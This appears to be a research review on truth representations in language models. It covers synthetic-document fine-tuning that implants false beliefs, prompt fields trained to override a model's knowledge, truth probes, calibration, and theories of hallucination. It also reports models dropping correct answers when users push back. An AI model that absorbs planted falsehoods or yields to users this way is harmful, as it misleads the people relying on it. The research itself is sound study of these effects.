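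Even when the purpose-built probe succeeds, the model may not represent the claim as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference.

### Consistency, credibility and repetition

Slocum and colleagues also tested what made the documents effective. They started with poor documents that conflicted in places with the description, referred to the claim only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents consistent and stating the claim plainly helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Apparent credibility hardly mattered, since results were about the same whether the documents named well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some of the results, but it also made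 the documents more generic.

Variety had a different effect from consistency. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained on a more varied set did little better on direct questions about the claim, but much better on tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant. A claim that appears in many settings is connected to more of what a model has learned.

The finding about credibility is compatible with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results. Each of their random strings always accompanied correct statements or always accompanied incorrect ones, and the effect was still small. The implanted documents all supported the same claim, so there were no conflicting claims to weigh by credibility.

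When two sources in a prompt disagree, their standing affects which claim a model favors. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, even though repetition adds no evidence.

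Implanting a claim can also make a model worse at telling real entities from made-up ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents and then asked it about unrelated people and companies. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. The average gap between the probabilities it gave to real and made-up entities fell from 87 percentage points to 31. The gap was 70 points when they instead trained the base model on the documents, before it had learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished model.

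Some of a model's apparent belief in an implanted claim could thus reflect a general loss of its ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is less of a worry for Slocum and colleagues' experiments, because they began each document with a special marker that the model did not have to predict. Nutter and colleagues found that such a marker removes much of the drift.

### False facts in the prompt

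Slocum and colleagues had to fine-tune a new model for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, placing each claim in the field before its document. They then put new claims in the field. One was that New York City is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada, and they tested the model with questions such as how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

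An answer counted as belief only if it followed the false claim and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because it almost always named the prompt when it followed a false claim. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on claims from two public datasets.

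The trained model was less likely than models fine-tuned on a single claim to maintain the false claim when a question presupposed the truth or when a user objected twice. It also had particular trouble with events after its training data ended, which were among the easiest claims for Slocum and colleagues to implant. The model had no other information about those events, and it tended to attribute the claim to the prompt.

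To test whether the trained model still internally represented false claims as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method for translating activations in the middle of a network into the words they push the output towards. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the translations. In the original model, false claims in the field produced many more of these words than true ones did, but in the trained model both produced about the same number. This is some evidence that the trained model no longer represented the claims as false, though it might have done so in a form that the lens doesn't translate into those words. The trained model kept most of its ability to distinguish real entities from fictional ones.

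Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the prompt. The model scored higher on several tests, but they warn that this training could have taught it to stop naming its source without changing how it treated the claim.

The marked field resembles the reliable source in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In training, the field always agreed with the document that followed, so relying on it improved the model's predictions whether or not the claims were true.

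### When text agrees on something false

Truth directions, personas and trusted sources can all arise from evidence about which statements fit together. A signal learned this way may follow whatever the text agrees on, whether or not it is true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A network that reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution 50% of the probability. A network of 86 million parameters assigned it 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem. Networks of up to 3 billion parameters assigned it 54–57% with random errors and 49–51% with consistent ones.

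Consistent errors in ordinary prose had the same effect. Krestnikov trained networks on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by fixed substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". On new paragraphs, the networks preferred the true version 46–49% of the time, no more often than chance. The mathematical experiments produced one exception, which Krestnikov cannot explain. Networks preferred correct solutions to those in which a simple false rule corrupted only the first multiplication.

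When writers agree, the best explanation is arguably that, in most cases, what they say is true. Suppose two writers independently get a fact right 70% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. They both give the right answer 49% of the time and the same wrong answer only 0.9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 98% of cases. A network that learned to follow agreement between such writers would mostly be following the truth.

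Krestnikov's results with random errors support this reply, though the advantage for the truth was modest. Even when each problem had four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give it. Slocum and colleagues had trouble getting egregious claims to take hold, which also supports it. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with what a model has read about orbits, tides and satellites, and even 40,000 documents may not overcome that. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well whether the claim would take hold (r² of about 0.6).

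But the reply depends on the writers being independent. If writers who were wrong all repeated the same popular misconception, two who agreed would be right 84% of the time. If the second writer copied the first, they would be right 70% of the time, the same as one writer alone. The reply is also weaker for claims that have little bearing on other facts. Little of what a model has read would conflict with a false report of Dustin Johnson's decision about LIV Golf, and Slocum and colleagues had some of their greatest success implanting claims of that kind. An internal truth signal therefore deserves less weight for recent events and isolated details than for facts that many people have checked in different ways.

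## Internal signals that an answer is right or wrong

When a model writes its own answer to a question, it can be wrong even where its training text was accurate, because it may never have learned the fact. The best-understood internal signal of this problem indicates whether the model recognises the name in the question, and is simpler than a truth direction.

### Recognising a name

Researchers at Anthropic traced this signal through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one identifiable thing, and tracked which features strengthened or weakened which others. One group of features, active by default whenever a user asks a question, pushes the model to say that it can't answer. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppress this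 group and the model says "basketball". The group stays active for an invented name, Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer.

A partly familiar name can lead to a hallucination. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model apparently had no title to recall and produced a plausible one. The mechanism responds to how familiar a name is, even when the model lacks the particular fact needed for a correct answer. Such errors should therefore be most common for people who appear often in the training text but with little detail.

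The researchers also found that the model invented an answer about Batkin when they turned up the familiar-name features by hand, or turned down those for unfamiliar names. This is good evidence that the features control the decision to answer, at least for these questions. It is less clear how general the account is, because the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

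Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in other models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some of these directions were active when the model could recall facts about an entity, and others when it could not, such as when the name belonged to an unfamiliar athlete. Strengthening these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent attributes for ones it didn't.

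Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, yet the directions also controlled the chat assistant's refusals. The base model had evidently already learned to distinguish known from unknown names by predicting text, and the later training used that distinction. They also found that the directions disrupt the attention in later layers that normally carries facts about an entity to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

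The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a related experiment on a small Google model. Adding Michael Jordan's features to "Michael Batkin" at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. But those features were specific to Jordan, so they may have supplied the answer directly instead of switching off a general refusal.

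### Truth directions and standards for belief

A model can recognise a name and still say something false about it, so researchers have also looked for a signal of truth itself. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for one without any labels. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no". A probe gives each text a probability p of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

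[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalises a probe that meets this condition by assigning 0.5 to every statement. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Truth would satisfy this objective, but so would any other property that belongs to exactly one text in each pair, such as being the answer most people would give. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so someone has to decide which end of its scale means true. In later tests, the method tended to find whatever property was most prominent in the prompts.

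In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to labelled examples, using simple true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. A direction computed from one topic often separated true from false statements on another. Shifting activations along such a direction could also make a Llama model treat a false statement as true.

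Mallen and Belrose (2023) tested whether a model still represents the right answer internally when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors in mathematics only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes still recovered the right answer when "Bob" was present, even for problems harder than those used to train the probes. Probes based on the difference between averages generalised best. However, the models still had to give the right answer whenever "Bob" was absent, so their training favoured keeping it available internally. The same can't be assumed for ordinary mistakes.

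Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised the most influential objections to these methods, also in 2023. They found that probes trained on plain statements often failed on their negations. A probe might, for example, have learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which remains the case in "Paris is not in France". They did not conclude that language models can't have beliefs. In their view, tracking the truth could help a model predict text, so the question is an empirical one. (Ravfogel and colleagues later demonstrated one way in which it does help.)

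"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. *Accuracy* requires the representation to be right about most things the model can be expected to know. *Coherence* requires it to respect logic, so that confidence in a claim falls as confidence in its negation rises. *Uniformity* requires the same representation to work across subjects, which rules out a separate probe for every dataset. *Use* requires the model's output to depend on it, as with a causal world-model.

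### A verdict in the scores but not in the answer

When an internal probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the model seems to contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) investigated where that information gets lost. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. The 1,200 items were built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a negation.

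The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules. But a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so it could not have succeeded by memorising which structures were valid. The probe still reached 0.90 on the 73 invalid conclusions that used nearly the same words as the valid ones in a different order.

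They then looked at the logit margin, here the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO, which can be computed without a probe. It reached 0.887, so the margin was nearly always higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But the model says NO only when the margin is negative, and every margin was above zero, so it answered YES every time. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.8 and 2.4. The margins rank the valid conclusions above the invalid ones, but the model still says YES to all four. With a cut-off of 2.93 instead of 0, all four answers would be right.

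The model needed a correction of about that size. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A single new threshold, fitted on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4%), apparently for the same reason. The examples moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and left the order of the items largely unchanged. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first, it reached 90%, about the same as the probe, so reasoning seems to add something that a new threshold can't.

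The correction requires information about the task. Villuri and colleagues could also find the threshold without labels, by placing it at the median margin, but only because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. If 90% had been valid, a median threshold would have rejected many valid conclusions. A threshold fitted for one wording of the question also worked less well for other wordings.

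Logic may explain only part of this result, because many of the false conclusions sounded odd even without the premises. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 without the premises and 0.96 with them. The best evidence of logical checking comes from conclusions in which two things had swapped roles. These sound equally natural either way, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 without the premises to 0.92 with them.

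It is unclear whether the small model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard, because its judgement of validity affected its scores on every item but never changed the word it produced.

### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent

Comparing the probe with the margin distinguishes three conditions in a model whose answers look like guesses. If the margin ranks the items well, the model is *miscalibrated*, and a new threshold should fix it. If only the probe ranks them well, the verdict is *concealed*. The network has computed it, but the final scores don't reflect it, so it has to be recovered from the activations. If neither ranks them well, the verdict is *absent*, or at least no linear probe can detect it.

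To test for absence, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of a different path, so the position alone gave no clue. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing. On paths of two or three steps, they reached 0.59 and 0.70, the study's largest advantage for a probe. The model could only partly do the task on these shorter paths.

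In the logic task, the advantage shrank as the models grew.

| Measure on the logic task | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free-form answers because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its scores instead of its replies avoids that problem, and the fitted threshold gives no further improvement.

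The probe had a small but potentially important advantage over the 4B model, with an overall accuracy of 95.0% against 93.2%, a difference of about 22 items. It was right on 52 (63%) of the 82 items that the model got wrong, so it must have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore correct some errors and introduce others.

Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across 90 combinations with ordinary answer words, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When arbitrary letters replaced the words, with "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, the 4B model's margin fell to an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in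 the wrong order. This is a fourth condition, in which the scores still contain information about the right answer but changing the threshold can't correct them.

Villuri and colleagues attribute the small model's bias towards YES to its size and pretraining rather than to training to please users, because the version without that training already had a similar bias.

### Clues in the visible answer

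Most studies that claim that models have hidden knowledge use ordinary generation, in which the model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether that answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusion themselves, and compared the probe with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness.

The text classifier, which used the ten features, did at least as well as the probe. With answers marked by keyword overlap, the classifier scored 0.87 and the probe 0.86. When two strong language models judged the answers instead, the classifier scored 0.95 on the 4B model's answers and the probe 0.82. These models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is visible in the text without looking at the activations. Marking by keywords makes the problem worse because it defines a "correct" answer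 partly by its surface features. Probing before the answer begins does not avoid the problem either, since four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe at that stage.

Many results in this field lack such a comparison. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) trained probes on answers to Hindi or English questions and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.99. But Singh marked answers by their word overlap with a reference, which counted fewer than 1% of Mistral-7B's answers to the Hindi and Hinglish questions as correct. Those few answers may have differed from the rest in many ways. A probe on Mistral's second layer alone reached 0.94 before the model had written a word, which suggests that the probe detected something simple in the question.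 In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues argue more generally that linear probes on a single layer pick up surface word patterns, and propose tracking how activations change from layer to layer.

Activations may still be informative during ordinary generation, since a probe and a text classifier can succeed on the same items for different reasons. But a probe's high score can't establish that a model has hidden knowledge if a classifier predicts correctness equally well from the answer's text.

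### One paper, two conclusions

The conclusion of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reversed when the baseline changed. The paper averaged a model's activations for correct and for incorrect answers to 50 multiple-choice questions, and used the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction". To answer a new question, the method chooses the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction.

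The paper exists in two versions. *Correctness Is a Direction* concluded that models encode correctness internally and lose much of it when they produce output. The other version, dated 6 October 2026, answers the question in its title with "Mostly Not". It is evidently the later one, since it extends the tests from five models to twelve and adds the baseline that overturns the first version's conclusion.

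The first version compared the direction with cloze scoring, which scores each option by how probable its text is after the question. This is a weak test of knowledge, because a correct option can have a low probability if it is oddly worded. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 48% with cloze scoring and 80% with the direction. The later version also showed the models all the options and had them choose a letter. These letter answers were more accurate than the direction for all twelve models on all three knowledge benchmarks, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. The direction was still usually more accurate than cloze scoring, so the original comparison was sound, but it did not support the claim about hidden knowledge.

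The two versions also differ on whether correctness has one direction or several. The first found that directions from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular, and inferred that models keep separate notions of correctness. Its own results make this doubtful, because in Qwen2.5-1.5B the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points even though its cosine similarity with the biology direction was below 0.16. Nearly perpendicular directions can still share a signal if each also contains much that is specific to its own examples. The later version reports that directions from different knowledge benchmarks align, and that only TruthfulQA's is nearly perpendicular to them.

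TruthfulQA is also where the direction did better than the output, in 11 of the 12 models and by up to 41 points. Its wrong options are popular misconceptions, and a model may assign them high probability because people repeat them. Armstrong and colleagues then computed a direction from the answers without the questions. This new direction kept 96% of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. That suggests the original direction mostly registers whether the answer's text is true in itself, regardless of the question. In Qwen2.5-14B the advantage disappeared because the model's output had caught up.

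Neither result guarantees that a detector will work on free-form answers. In the first version, the researchers had a model generate five answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's ordinary answer. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have given 46.7%.

### The answer a model keeps

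All these tests stop after one answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested a probe on the next turn of a conversation. Tran trained the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions, to predict whether an answer was correct from the activations over its words. Tran then kept the probe fixed while a simulated user replied. The table shows what happened to the model's answers to 200 questions.

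| User's reply | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Says only that the answer seems wrong | 12 | 71 |
| Names the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Names a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

For the 81 wrong answers that the model repeated when asked to answer again, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probe tracked truth, the score should have stayed low. The score also rose when the model adopted the right answer from the user, and fell when the user persuaded the model to abandon a right one. Tran concludes that the score is associated with the answer the model keeps.

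The 0.38 overstates the effect, because the probe had trained on the same questions and so began with unusually low scores for the wrong answers. On questions it had not seen, the rise was 0.32. Probes trained on shuffled labels showed no comparable rise, so a general shift in activations between the first and second turns doesn't easily explain the result. The finding held on unseen questions for Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, for Llama-3-8B, but not for the other four models in that test. Tran didn't change any activations, so nobody knows whether the signal makes the model keep its answer or only accompanies it.

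Even so, the result suggests that a probe may be unreliable outside the setting where it was tested. After a user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness dropped from 0.85 to 0.65 on unseen questions. Another signal, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true, kept an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.86. This signal requires no access to activations.

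The model's 81 persistent errors were also hard to correct from within the conversation. Starting a new chat fixed none of them. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly. Naming the correct answer fixed at least three quarters of the errors.

### One notion of correctness or several

The signals in these studies respond to different things: a familiar name, a conclusion that follows from its premises, a true sentence, or an answer that the model will repeat. They often agree, since a model is more likely to be right about a familiar person and to repeat an answer it has good grounds for. They disagree in cases like the invented Karpathy paper. A conclusion can also follow from false premises, so a probe for validity does not test for truth.

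*The Confidence Manifold* gives the best evidence for a simple common structure. Across nine models from five families, the information that separated correct from incorrect statements occupied only three to eight dimensions, and nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Moving activations along the learned direction also changed the models' behaviour. But three to eight dimensions could contain several overlapping signals, and a compact representation of correctness on one kind of question may not apply to another.

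There is also reason to expect a model's activations to be a more dependable signal of whether it will refuse or make something up than of whether its answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. The model chooses whether to refuse, so something in its activations must determine that choice. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it at all. In the experiments, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the question's subject. On questions about obscure topics, they made the predictions 2.5 points worse.

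The evidence therefore points to several partly overlapping internal signals rather than a single notion of correctness. Nobody has shown that any of these signals meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The known-entity features have the strongest evidence of use, but they represent familiarity rather than correctness. The directions that Marks and Tegmark found meet the accuracy and use standards for simple statements, but do less well on coherence and uniformity.

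### What access to activations adds

Output scores don't reveal some errors, because the model is confident in its wrong answer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much a probe adds beyond the model's output confidence. Across 14 models, controlling for that confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe's signal. The remaining signal could help catch confident errors. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, so a monitor that works on one model may fail on another.

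*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gain was 0.004 or less when the task was to detect identifiers missing from a fixed database. The detector was already close to perfect on that task without activations, and activations alone also did very well.

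The main contrary evidence comes from numerical estimates. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length. Part of the gain may come from the linear model, which could estimate a region's unemployment from what the network represents about its industry and income, even if the network never stored the figure. Training on other statistics also gave better estimates, without any known values for the target statistic, so fitting to the target can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison was with the written answer, and the language model's probabilities over possible numbers might have contained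 some of the same information.

The value of internal access therefore depends on what else is available. The text of the 0.6B model's answers contained no information about validity, but its output scores contained most of what a probe could find. For short answers from a fixed list, someone who can see those scores gains little from the activations. On the logic task, the gain was 0.076 AUROC at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. It was larger for tasks the model could only partly do and for popular misconceptions. Apart from the economic estimates, the evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. If the trend on the logic task continues, larger models will have much better output scores, which a probe will have to beat to be worth using.

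## Calibration, agreement between samples, and statistical guarantees

A signal with a high AUROC usually ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the ranking doesn't show how often the top answers are wrong. Anyone deciding whether to act on an answer without checking it needs to know that rate. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often claims with that score are true, so that claims given 70% confidence are true 70% of the time.

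### Measuring calibration

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. The model then tried to prove or refute them. The researchers excluded conjectures that were already solved or unclearly stated. Of the remaining 87, the model settled nine.

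| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share settled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513.

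The model's stated probabilities add up to about 54 successes, six times the actual total of nine. They were still useful for choosing between conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. Four of the nine successes were among the 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or higher.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher groups the answers, because errors within a group can cancel. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to some wrong answers and 10% to an equal number of correct ones. If all the answers go into one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so the ECE is zero.

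A low ECE can be uninformative even when the grouping is sensible. A forecaster who gave every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have had an ECE of zero, since that is the share the model settled, but would not have helped anyone choose which to attempt. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a similar example of a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day.

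Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. The best known is the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, which makes the rule "proper". Scoring by the absolute difference between q and y would not be proper, because a forecaster who thought rain 70% likely would do best by saying 100%.

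The term p(1 − p) rewards forecasts that separate one case from another. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who can tell the days with a 90% chance of rain from those with a 10% chance, and says so, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09.

The model's Brier score on the conjectures was 0.351, which is worse than it would have scored by assigning 50% to every conjecture. Assigning 10.3% to every conjecture would have scored 0.093, but nobody knew in advance to use 10.3%.

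### How well calibrated current models are

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also give a meaningful probability that their own answers were true, and this signal later continued to work in Tran's simulated conversations. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but much less well after reinforcement learning, according to calibration plots OpenAI published in 2023.

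Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models. Training on preferences between answers increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average but hardly changed accuracy. The difference in calibration almost vanished when Moon divided each model's raw scores by a single fitted constant. The training had therefore exaggerated the models' probabilities without destroying the information in them.

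Results for more recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was consistently underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models beat the human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. On filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reported an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task.

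The same model can also be much better calibrated on some questions than on others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. That 16-point gap is far smaller than the 51-point gap on the conjectures. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the list contained only conjectures the model thought it could probably settle, and such a list will include many on which it overestimated its chances.

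### Hallucination in calibrated text generators

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that is calibrated as a generator of text must hallucinate about certain facts at a predictable rate, so better calibration does not always reduce hallucination. A model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur in real text, on average, with the same probability. This concerns the text a model generates unprompted, and is separate from whether its stated confidence is accurate.

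Their example is posts about what people had for lunch. Suppose a training set has ten posts, in which one lunch appears three times, another appears twice, and five appear once each. To estimate the chance that the next post will describe a new lunch, we can hold back each post in turn and check whether its lunch appears in the other nine. It doesn't for the five posts whose lunches appear only once, so the estimate is 50%. Alan Turing devised this estimator, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

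A calibrated model must therefore give lunches it has never seen about 50% of its probability. It can't tell which of them took place, and for every real lunch there are a vast number of plausible ones that never happened. Nearly all of that 50% therefore goes to falsehoods. With n training documents, the bound that holds with at least 99% probability is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

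where M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, and F/H is the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. Suppose there are a million posts, half a million lunches appear once, there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and miscalibration is 0.02. The model must then hallucinate in at least 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007 of its posts, or 47%.

The bound holds even when every post in the training set is true, but it applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, so the bound doesn't explain why models have so often invented references. Limited model capacity is one possible cause.

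The bound also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others to be true or to come up in a post. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version without the assumption about how often facts come up is meaningless once the training set is large enough. That version multiplies the term 300F/H by n. In the lunch example, the term would be 300, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

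*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models, concentrating their probability on well-learned facts. A system that answers from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" need never hallucinate. Its outputs would match the statistics of ordinary text poorly, but its stated confidence could still be accurate.

### Why grading rewards guesses

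*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that can answer questions or decline to. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a response "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes responses is at least about twice the classifier's. For birthdays missing from the training data, the classifier can only guess and is wrong half the time, so the model is wrong almost every time it answers.

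Companies train their models further to reduce such errors, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how benchmarks are scored. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess to maximize its score. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

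They propose stating a threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. Proper scoring rules are, up to scaling, mixtures of threshold scores like this one, so a model that did well at every threshold would also have a good Brier score.

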